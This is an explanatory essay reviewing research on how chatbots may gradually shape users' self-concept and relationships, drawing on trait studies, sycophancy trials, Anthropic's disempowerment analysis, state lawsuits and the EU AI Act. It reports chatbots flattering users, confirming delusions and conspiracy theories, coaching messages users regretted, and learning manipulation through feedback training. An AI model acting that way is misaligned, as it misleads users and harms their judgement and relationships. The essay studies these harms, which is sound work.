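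### Why it might resist

Joan has had decades to form an opinion of herself, whereas few Americans have firm views on basic income. If weakly held beliefs are easier to change, as Wu and colleagues found, her opinion of herself should change less than a half-formed opinion of a policy.

Friends, relatives and events can also contradict what people believe about themselves. Osler says her sister would happily confirm that Osler is a bossy older sister, but might doubt her if she claimed to be a quiet one. If a chatbot persuaded Joan that she interviews badly, and she then got the job offer she has been hoping for, she would find the offer hard to explain away.

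Corrections from other people don't always make someone's view of themselves more accurate. Families may keep bringing up childhood mistakes, as Osler notes, and a malicious partner may discourage any story in which the other person is capable or independent. A chatbot that offers a different story might be a better check for someone in that position.

In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) question whether people have a finished self that they could describe accurately. They describe a "relational self", an ongoing process that happens through other people, institutions and tools. If they are right, researchers can't compare a chatbot user with a version of her that is free of outside influence. They don't need to, because the right baseline is the same user if she had kept a diary or rung her sister instead, and both of those would have influenced her too.

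How much a chatbot can change someone's view of themselves probably depends on how easily they can check the belief against experience. Someone who thinks she is punctual can find out whenever she has a train to catch, but she may never get decisive evidence about whether she trusts people too easily. If so, chatbots should have the most influence on vague, evaluative beliefs, and on people who spend little time with friends who could correct them.

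### Self-ratings before and after one conversation

*AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people start to describe themselves more the way a chatbot describes itself. In the study, 92 US adults rated how well 20 traits (12 positive and 8 negative) applied to them, from 0 to 100%, before and after chatting with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes. A random half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

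GPT-4o answered the same questionnaire 100 times, and the researchers took its average answers as its traits. Whether or not a model really has a personality, this gave them a fixed point to measure from. With *s* for a person's ratings and *a* for the model's, all written as fractions between 0 and 1:

- distance = |*s*₁ − *a*₁| + |*s*₂ − *a*₂| + … + |*s*₂₀ − *a*₂₀|
- alignment = distance before the conversation − distance after it

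| Topics | Distance before | Distance after | Average move towards the AI, per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 4.19 | 3.83 | 1.8 points out of 100 |
| Impersonal | 4.55 | 4.38 | 0.8 points out of 100 |

The shift was statistically significant only among participants who discussed personal topics, and it was significantly larger for them than for those who discussed impersonal topics. Every participant talked to the AI, and the researchers randomized only the topic. Their most reliable result is therefore the difference between the two groups, about one point per trait.

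Across all 92 people, Cohen's *d* for the shift was 0.51. This version of *d* divides the average shift by how much the shifts varied from person to person, so it shows that people shifted fairly consistently, not that they shifted far. In the personal group, the shift was 0.22 standard deviations of people's distance from the AI.

People's ratings also stayed much closer to their own earlier ratings than to other people's. Between the two questionnaires, the average person's ratings changed by a total of 1.57 on the same distance scale, while two different participants were on average 5.36 apart. Most of this change was unrelated to the AI's traits, since on balance it brought people only 0.25 closer to them.

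Members of the personal group became slightly more alike. The average distance between two of them fell about 5%, from 5.32 to 5.07 (*d* = 0.31), as one would expect if everyone moved towards the same point. The evidence for this convergence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers treated all 1,035 pairs among 46 people as separate observations, although each person appears in 45 of them, and didn't run the same test on the impersonal group.

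Human friends also come to see themselves as more similar to each other, and earlier research found the same after a single conversation between two people. But each small group of friends converges on a different mixture of personalities, whereas millions of people may talk to one model. If the model's effect lasted, it could make self-descriptions less varied across a whole population.

Longer conversations were correlated with more alignment (*r* = 0.245), with length explaining about 6% of the variation in alignment. People could choose when to stop after five minutes and ten turns, so those who liked the chatbot may have both stayed longer and identified with it more. Alignment did correlate with enjoyment. Researchers would have to assign conversation length at random to find out whether it affects alignment.

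The chatbot shifted how people rated themselves without telling them what they were like. Only about 13 of the 1,919 turns mentioned any of the traits, and 33 of the 46 people in the personal group noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Li, Song and colleagues think that people picked up the model's personality from its language and absorbed some of it. Another explanation is that a pleasant chat about one's dreams improves one's mood. If GPT-4o rated itself high on the good traits and low on the bad ones, anyone who felt better about themselves would appear to become more like it. The researchers never varied the model's personality, so they can't separate the two explanations. Testing a gloomy chatbot would help, because if people absorb a model's personality, its users would rate themselves as gloomier even if they enjoyed the conversation.

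Nobody knows how long the shift lasted, because the researchers gave the second questionnaire straight after the chat and didn't contact people again. They call the shift short-term but think it could accumulate with repeated use. It is unlikely to accumulate at full strength. The personal group closed 8.5% of its distance from the model in one conversation. If Joan closed 8.5% of her remaining distance every evening and none of the change faded, about 2% of her original distance would be left after 42 evenings, and she would describe herself almost exactly as GPT-4o does. Presumably most of each shift fades, or later conversations have much less effect than the first.

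Related effects vary in how long they last, so they don't clearly show how quickly a change in self-understanding fades. The value shift that Rahman and colleagues measured disappeared by the next task. But they also cite an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and stayed there when those people later made decisions alone.

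### Three weeks with an affirming chatbot

The best evidence on several weeks of use comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which reports five main experiments with 3,075 people in the United States. The chatbots were all GPT-4o with different instructions.

In the first experiment, 228 participants each described a personal problem and rated the kinds of support they would look for, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted much more emotional support (0.77 SD) and validation (0.64 SD) from the person, but about as much practical information from either. In the second experiment, 391 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (0.54 SD) and validation (0.73 SD), but no better for information. An affirming chatbot therefore mostly adds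 the kinds of support people would rather get from someone close to them.

In the third experiment, each of 592 people named someone they would normally go to with their problem, then talked it through with one of the two chatbots. Those who got the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). Both effects were somewhat larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners. The experiment did not measure whether people actually contacted the person less afterward. If Joan reacted the same way, though, she might ring her sister less often and lose some of the corrections that are supposed to protect her.

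The fourth was the three-week trial, in which Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. The sample matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. People in the three AI groups were asked to have twelve conversations, four a week, each with at least seven turns. They chose from 16 topics where easy agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. About 84% completed all twelve conversations.

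The researchers made the neutral chatbot by having a second model remove affirming language from each reply. They gave the challenging chatbot a hidden earlier exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws in their reasoning. The group without AI only filled in surveys at the start and end.

The system deleted the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbots had no record of earlier sessions. Even so, people in both the neutral and the sycophantic group felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group. No other measure taken after each session rose in this way. Joan could evidently come to feel known by a chatbot that has no information about her at the start of each evening. This may be partly because a reply that approvingly restates her own account feels like understanding, whether or not the account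 is right.

The other main results compare the sycophantic group with the neutral one:

| Outcome | Difference in the sycophantic group (SD) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between feeling understood by people and by the AI | 0.25 smaller | yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | yes |
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | 0.19 smaller | yes |
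| Rating oneself above specific people in one's life | 0.11 higher | no (*p* = 0.08) |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | no |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | no |
| Time spent with others | 0.03 lower | no |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | no |

The trial found no clear evidence that three weeks of affirmation inflated people's opinion of themselves or made them less humble. This counts against a common fear about sycophancy, and the topics were ones where such effects could plausibly have appeared. But the results don't rule out small effects. Based on the published *p*-value, the effect on rating oneself above the average person could plausibly lie anywhere from roughly −0.05 to 0.17 SD. Twelve increases of 0.01 SD with no fading would total 0.12 SD, well within that range.

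Satisfaction with social life averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral one. The two groups spent about as much time with other people, so the difference seems to lie in how that time felt. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues attribute it to a contrast between the chatbot and the people in users' lives. In the neutral group, users felt 0.56 points more understood by those people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers couldn't assign the gap at random, so something else might have affected both it and satisfaction. They had also registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome.

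The 0.20 SD figure comes from a comparison with a neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show whether chatbots in general make people less satisfied than they would be without one.

Another possible explanation is that people who describe their conflicts to an affirming chatbot end up thinking worse of everybody involved. The team tested this in another experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to the neutral one. This counts against the simplest version of Joan's story, in which sympathy turns her against Beth. But earlier work by Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic conversation made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict, so the evidence on single conversations is mixed.

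In the trial, the weaker preference for friends and family as advisers, a difference of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, appeared early and persisted. This pattern is consistent with an influence that reaches its final level quickly, but not with a steady build-up.

The main effects also weren't concentrated among people with weaker social networks or more trust in AI. This is some evidence against the idea that good friends protect people from them, although the trial may have been too small to detect such differences.

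In the fifth experiment, 500 people had three short exchanges with each version, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective.

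### Narrating oneself to a chatbot

Questionnaires like these measure self-concept and feelings about other people, but they don't record how Joan tells the story of her friendships, which is what Osler's account is about. Osler separates self-knowledge (facts about oneself), self-understanding (how one interprets them) and self-narratives (the stories people construct about who they are and are becoming). On her view, these stories take shape in conversation, as a listener asks about one detail, ignores another and reacts to a third.

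Osler argues that a chatbot can take part in this because many people experience it as a "quasi-other". They know it isn't conscious, but they still address it as "you" and feel they have a continuing relationship with it. If someone describes an awkward conversation at work and Claude calls them brave, they have a new way to judge what they did.

Osler thinks this can help, particularly for lonely people, who may lose some of their sense of who they are when nobody responds to their stories. One of her worries is that the chatbot gets too much authority. She takes the term "narrative deference" from the philosopher Eleanor Byrne, who uses it when one person has authority over the story of an experience central to another's life. Users may defer to a chatbot because it seems impartial and draws on so much text, even though that text contains common prejudices about which lives are normal.

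Osler also worries that users have too much control over the conversation. They choose what to disclose and how to ask, so they can get a favourite story confirmed and mistake the result for somebody else's opinion. Her example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor in 2021 after he set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his companion on the app Replika had told him he was. Doctors later diagnosed him with psychosis. The case shows that this can happen, but it is so extreme that it provides little evidence about ordinary users.

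A user could have too much control over a conversation and also give the chatbot too much authority, though these sound like opposite problems. For example, Joan tells the chatbot her story that she pushes people away, the chatbot repeats it in better prose, and she then defers to it as if it were an outside view.

Leuenberger examines how relationships with AI companions such as Replika, which passed 40 million users in 2025, shape self-conceptions, the images people have of themselves. A conversation that is entirely about the user can prompt introspection, as a diary does, and an agreeable companion can make a person more confident. Users can also try out sides of themselves that they would hide from others, idealised versions of themselves, or entirely different personas. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found users of the role-play service Character.AI doing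 much the same, and describes them as both performers and directors.

The same agreeableness creates the first of Leuenberger's risks. Someone who is cruel to a friend will usually meet anger or rejection, but a companion may carry on as if nothing had happened, and the user may conclude that the behavior is tolerable. Her other risks come from the relationship itself:

- It asks for no commitment, vulnerability or empathy, so it may add little meaning to an identity that partly depends on it.
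- The company can change or close it at any time. When Luka, the company behind Replika, altered its chatbots' personalities, some users described the experience as heartbreaking.
- Other people may mock or ignore it, which makes it harder for the user to feel at ease with that part of who they are.

In *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable their AI companion is. This might not help, because in the experiment where people chose between chatbots, most preferred the sycophantic version even after trying the alternatives. The people whose self-image most needs challenging may also be the least likely to make their companion less agreeable.

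### What users say about it themselves

For *Encountering Generative AI*, Kvietkute and Ness (2025) interviewed sixteen people in Norway, aged 20 to 25, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Some used ChatGPT for the kind of narration Osler describes. One had pasted in a 5,000-word autobiography and asked whether the patterns in it made sense. Another had asked why they always fell for unavailable partners. Participants valued being able to say things without embarrassment, and one said ChatGPT had revealed patterns they hadn't noticed.

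They were also sceptical. "It always tries to find links, even when they might not be there," one said. Several used its interpretations to help them think, whether or not the interpretations were true, which is quite different from narrative deference. Kvietkute and Ness distinguish people who consult ChatGPT and then decide for themselves from people who let it decide. Most participants fell somewhere between the two, but one admitted that "sometimes I just do what it says". The researchers worry that people who consult ChatGPT could come to defer to it out of habit, without choosing to.

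The interviews included only people who already used ChatGPT regularly for reflection or emotional matters, so they show how some young adults build it into their thinking about themselves, but not how many do. They also can't reveal influence that participants hadn't noticed. In the experiment by Li, Song and colleagues, most people whose ratings could have shifted noticed no influence.

Fan and Liu (2025), in *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, could check what people said against what they typed. They followed sixteen adults in China with mild to moderate distress, who talked to Baidu's Ernie Bot twice a week for four weeks and kept a diary. The transcripts and questionnaires changed as follows:

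| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between users' words and the chatbot's | 14.8% | 31.6% |
| Average references to the chatbot's earlier statements | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Positive emotion words in users' messages | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Score on a scale of finding meaning in difficult events | 23.8 | 28.4 |

In their diaries, some participants seemed to adopt the chatbot's language when writing about their own lives. In the first week, most called its suggestions interesting or new. By the third, several were trying out its ways of seeing a problem, such as treating a difficulty as a series of manageable steps. One began to write about career paths they had never considered, after the chatbot asked every week whether there was another way to look at their situation. Others still saw the chatbot as a formulaic prompt.

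Of these studies, this one comes closest to tracking how a person's account of themselves changes over time, and most of the change looks welcome. But it had no comparison group. People who join a study when distressed often feel better a month later anyway, and writing a diary may help by itself. The researchers had also set up the chatbot to be supportive and to encourage reflection. The growing overlap in vocabulary is ambiguous too, because two speakers who keep returning to the same problem will share more words, and the model may have copied the user first.

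A study that compares users' chatbot conversations with their diaries can trace how a phrase passes from the chatbot into a diary, but it can't show whether the user's account of themselves would have changed anyway.

### The account of a life over months

Researchers have measured trait ratings a few minutes apart, confidence in decisions, and satisfaction and intellectual humility over three weeks. Memory had no significant effect on self-efficacy in the five-day trial. None of these experiments measured how a person's account of their own life changes over months. Osler is most concerned about this part of self-understanding, where Joan's friendship with Beth could become the latest of many betrayals.

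*AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviews 102 human-computer interaction papers on AI and the self, published between 2013 and July 2025. It identifies six definitions of the self in these papers and describes their findings as fragmented across fields such as education, health care and creative work. Two studies could both report an effect on "the self" even though one measured confidence and the other analysed diaries.

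Psychologists already score life stories on how much control the narrator has over events, how coherent the story is, and whether bad episodes lead to good outcomes or good episodes to bad ones. In a trial, several hundred people might tell an interviewer the story of an important friendship, use an assigned chatbot for six months, and then tell the story again. Raters who didn't know which chatbot each person had used would score both versions. They could detect that a participant now describes the friendship as a slow betrayal, even if she still rates herself as an equally good judge of character.

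The hardest part would be getting a baseline, because few regular users would agree to give up chatbots for six months. Comparing a neutral chatbot with an affirming one would be easier, but it would show only how affirmation affects the stories, not how chatbots in general do.

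## When a lasting change wrongs the user

If a six-month trial found that an affirming chatbot had changed how people tell the story of a friendship, that alone wouldn't mean the chatbot had wronged them. People would be badly off if nobody ever changed them. Teachers change what their students believe and sometimes what they care about. Therapists change how clients see their past, and a good friend can make a shy person bolder without either of them planning it.

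A critic of Joan's chatbot therefore has to explain how its influence differs from a good friend's. A bad result doesn't prove that the chatbot wronged her, since a doctor's sound advice can also turn out badly. An influence might be acceptable if Joan would have consented to it beforehand, if she endorses it afterward, if it worked through reasons she could inspect, or if she can reverse it. Each of these tests gives the wrong answer in some cases.

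### Would the earlier user have consented?

Therapy is the best case for this test. A woman who asks a therapist to make her less afraid of other people has chosen the change, even if she can't know how it will feel. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, but Recital 29, one of the explanatory notes before its articles, makes a similar allowance for lawful psychological treatment, for example with the patient's explicit consent.

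Joan asked for something much narrower, an opinion on one quarrel. If someone had asked her on the first evening whether she wanted to spend six weeks becoming warier of everybody, she would presumably have said no. The test therefore counts against her chatbot, which seems right.

But people also refuse changes that would be good for them. A man who has bullied his brother for years might avoid any conversation that he knew would make him ashamed, but a friend who gets him to see what he did hasn't wronged him. Whether someone would have refused a change can also depend on which evening counts as "earlier", as it does when a company scores a chatbot by a user's initial preferences.

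A weaker version requires consent only to the process. The bully might agree to an honest talk without knowing where it would lead. Joan could likewise agree to talk to a chatbot, but her consent would mean little unless she knew how often it sides with the person telling the story.

### Does the later user endorse the change?

Cases of regret are the best argument for asking the later self. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed real conversations with Claude. In one group of about 50, users had sent partners, relatives and people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The test also gives the right answer about the bully if he is later glad his friend spoke up.

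Another group of about 50 users shows the flaw in the test. They had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and other distorted stories with Claude's agreement, and some had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most still believed the stories, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. The influence that changed their beliefs had also made them approve of the change. Joan, too, may be glad after six weeks that she finally sees what Beth is like, but she would be just as glad if she were wrong about Beth.

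Her approval would count for more if it lasted once she had a fuller view of what had happened. She could take a month off, hear Beth's account, reread the conversations, and learn that the chatbot would have sympathised with Beth just as readily. Even this check can fail, because some users in the study had built theories in which any new evidence confirmed the plot.

### Could the user inspect the reasons?

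A mathematics teacher who proves a theorem gives students every step to check. If they change their minds, they do so by their own judgement, and nobody has to side with their earlier or later selves to decide whether the influence was fair.

The test is too strict, though, to apply to every influence. A grieving man may become more hopeful because a friend cooks him dinner every Sunday, even if the friend never gives him an argument for hope. Children learn to trust other people long before they can assess reasons for doing so.

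The test is also too lenient if it looks at reasons one at a time. Joan could check forty true reasons to doubt Beth without noticing what the chatbot had left out. Even the perfect reasoner in the Bayesian spiral model can make this mistake. The test therefore has to cover the whole series of reasons, including how the chatbot selected them. Joan knows that her sister is loyal to her and can allow for that, but she has no comparable knowledge of the chatbot.

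### Can the user reverse it?

A person who tries out a bolder version of herself in a role-play app can drop it next week if it doesn't suit her. Reversible changes leave people free to correct mistakes, including mistakes about themselves.

Reversibility is a better guide to how much harm an influence does than to whether it is wrong. Learning to read is practically irreversible but wrongs nobody, and a lie can wrong someone even if the liar admits it the next morning. Even if Joan's opinion of Beth recovers in a year, Beth may have made other friends by then and stopped answering. Joan also has to want to change back, which she won't if the influence has made her approve of it.

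Of the four tests, the one based on inspectable reasons seems the most useful, provided it covers the whole series of conversations and makes an exception for ordinary kindness. Joan's complaint would be strongest if the company knew that its chatbot favoured the person telling the story and could have corrected this or told her about it, but did neither.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

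*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) judges influence by comparing it with deliberative polling, which many people already regard as fair. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, a random sample of citizens state their views on some policies. They then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups with people who may disagree, question competing experts, and state their views again.

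Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons for using this as a standard. People can accept the procedure without agreeing beforehand on which way opinion should move. Participants usually learn something. And if they change their minds, they do so mainly for reasons they recognise as good, which is close to the test of inspectable reasons.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls with 2,460 participants, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed one of the poll topics and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations averaged about ten minutes.

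For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the chatbot conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it after the chats too. This association was statistically significant for both the US policy questions (*p* = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (*p* = 0.01), but there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although people found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

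On the US policy questions, the polls had narrowed the spread of opinion by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31. After the chats, the spread was 0.11 points wider and the party gap had hardly changed. Entrenchment would widen the spread, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause. But they didn't test that explanation, and the increase wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07).

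Averages can hide entrenchment, so a match between them is weak reassurance about individuals. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt also concede that a model could move people in the "right" direction by using faulty arguments or telling them only one side. They don't want companies to train models to match the polls. They see a missing or negative association as a reason to investigate, but the chatbot might still have given people better information than the poll did.

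### Could the same standard apply to self-understanding?

A random sample of citizens can't tell Joan whether she trusts people too easily, because they don't know her. The benchmark also depends on asking everyone about the same thing. If 100 people each rate the statement "I trust people too easily" about themselves, the gullible ones should raise their ratings and the guarded ones lower theirs, so a good process might leave the average unchanged.

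Researchers could replace the citizens with people who know the user. Joan, her sister and a colleague might compare memories, read old messages and question a therapist. In a trial, half of several hundred participants would meet this way and half would talk to a chatbot. A friend with no other role in the trial would rate each participant beforehand, and the researchers could see which group's self-ratings moved closer to the friends' ratings.

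Such a trial would be informative, but its standard would have less authority than that of a deliberative poll. A cross-section of the public has a good claim to be heard on a policy because the policy binds everyone, but Joan's relatives have no such claim over the story of her life. Some families would also use the meeting to push a member back into her old role.

A standard for how a conversation is conducted applies to chatbots better than a standard for what the user ends up believing. If a user talks to a chatbot about a friend over a month, the company could measure how often the chatbot raises the friend's side or suggests asking someone who was there. It could do this without knowing whether the user's final opinion of herself was correct.

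### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues take a different approach, by asking whether a conversation could lead users away from the facts or from their own values. They define three kinds of disempowerment:

- In reality distortion, a person's beliefs become less accurate. Joan might become certain that Beth meant to hurt her.
- In value-judgment distortion, a person's judgements stop reflecting their own values. Joan might put self-protection ahead of loyalty because the chatbot told her to.
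- In action distortion, a person acts against their own values. Joan might send Beth a cold message that the chatbot wrote and that she would never have written.

Neither losing a skill nor deferring to someone else is disempowering in itself. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS is no less empowered. A patient who relies on a doctor is vulnerable to disempowerment, but whether it happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her own best interests.

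Transcripts seldom reveal what users value, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. They sampled 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the remaining 110,233. Failing to correct a minor error would count as mild reality distortion potential, and confirming a delusion as severe. Anthropic, where the two lead researchers worked, published these approximate rates:

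| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value-judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried the most risk. About 8% of them had moderate or severe potential of some kind, according to the paper, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure nearer 9.5%. The rate was 5% to 6% for health and for society and culture. It was below 1% for software, which came up in about 40% of all conversations and so lowers the overall rates. Those rates therefore understate the risk for someone like Joan.

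Reality distortion potential came most often from sycophantic validation and most often concerned what other people think and feel. In most of these conversations, the potential grew as the exchange went on. For values and actions, it mostly stayed level.

Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they got, and seldom pushed back. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily gave up their judgement and Claude went along with it. "Manipulation" is therefore a poor description of many of the conversations. Claude could still have wronged these users, as a doctor can wrong patients by prescribing whatever they ask for.

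### Ratings, trends and what a transcript leaves out

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but this is to be expected because regret was often one of those signs. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, which is further evidence against relying on users' later approval.

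In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued for months. A growing number of conversations about risky subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. As the models made fewer simple mistakes, people may also have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations, which would make risky ones a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

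The rates for severe potential are uncertain too. The stronger model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings 96% of the time, but this check used only 50 conversations, too few to detect a false alarm rate of one in 2,000. That rate would account for about two thirds of the severe reality distortion cases. Regret may also be undercounted, because the researchers could see it only if a user expressed it to Claude in the same conversation. Joan might regret her message to Beth for years without telling the chatbot.

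The study is least informative about gradual change. If Joan used Claude every evening that week, her conversations could enter the sample only as separate, unlinked items, and most would probably be rated none or mild. Sharma and colleagues expect repeated disempowerment to compound, but they couldn't test this. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, which is the problem of trajectory neglect.

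### Delusions and lawsuits

Some people have developed or deepened delusions during long use of chatbots. Sharma and colleagues cite a medical journal article on such cases, and their own sample includes long conversations in which Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of organised stalking or had a divine identity. Mehta and colleagues analysed transcripts from another 19 such people.

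On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of encouraging paranoia, giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people to kill themselves or hurt others. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states also allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforces their delusions. These allegations are unproven. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, that it has built strong protections for young users, and that it will keep adding safeguards.

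Such cases can't establish what chatbots typically do to people. Lawyers and journalists look for the worst outcomes, and some of these people would have become ill anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 million people use chatbots and 1 in 1,000 would develop a delusion this year without them. Many of those 500,000 people would discuss the delusion with a chatbot. If chatbots raised the total by a tenth, there would be 50,000 extra cases, but nobody could identify them by reading case reports.

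Reassuring averages can't rule out rare, severe harm either. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including one such person. Its average result would look the same with or without the harm. The state suits won't settle this, because they rest on consumer protection law and a court could decide them without estimating ChatGPT's effect on the average user.

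### Could the EU's manipulation ban cover gradual harm?

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI practices since 2 February 2025. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which a practice must meet to be banned. The guidelines also recommend reading the ban narrowly because the penalties are so high.

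**The ban applies only if a company places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.** This condition is easy to meet. The ban covers general-purpose chatbots, and a company that sells one must take reasonable steps to prevent harmful manipulation.

**The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.** This is probably the hardest condition for a series of acceptable replies to meet. Nobody has to intend the manipulation. According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques because training on human feedback rewards them, much as the small model did in Williams and colleagues' experiments. But the ban doesn't cover incidental manipulative behaviour if the company has taken appropriate precautions, and a slight tendency to sympathise with users might well count as incidental.

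A chatbot could also deceive a user even if every reply is true. The guidelines recommend looking to European consumer law for guidance, and under that law a company can mislead people through the way it presents accurate information. A chatbot that kept mentioning Beth's faults and left out her kindness might mislead the user in this way, although the ban does not cover lawful persuasion.

**The technique must aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect.** It must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they wouldn't otherwise have made. Ending the friendship is a decision, but Joan's new belief that she trusts people too easily isn't. The guidelines mention effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, but the article still requires a decision. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, had urged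 lawmakers to extend "behaviour" to preferences, which would have brought the law closer to covering changes in how people see themselves.

Regulators also need a baseline to apply the words "wouldn't otherwise have made". They don't have to wait until the effect has fully appeared, but they need good reason to think it likely. They would normally consider the average person in the affected group, though they can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

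**The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.** The law clearly allows for this harm to be gradual. Recital 29 refers to harms that "may be accumulated over time", and the European Commission says psychological harm may build up without being obvious at first. Its guidelines give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. Losing one friend might not be serious enough to count as significant harm. Short-lived, reversible effects also count for less, unless they happen often.

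There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. Companies aren't responsible for outside causes that they could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as unknown troubles in a user's personal life. Joan's quarrel with Beth began before she opened the app, so her transcripts would be weak evidence of causation. A randomised trial in which more users cut off friends after talking to the same chatbot than after talking to a neutral one would be much stronger evidence.

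The ban could therefore cover harm that builds up over many acceptable replies, but Joan's case as it stands would probably fail on the second condition and perhaps on the fourth. A company that knew its replies were pushing users towards seriously harmful decisions and changed nothing would be in a much weaker position. A company that had only ever studied single replies might argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. But the guidelines set an objective standard for foreseeability, so not having looked for the harm may be a weak defence.
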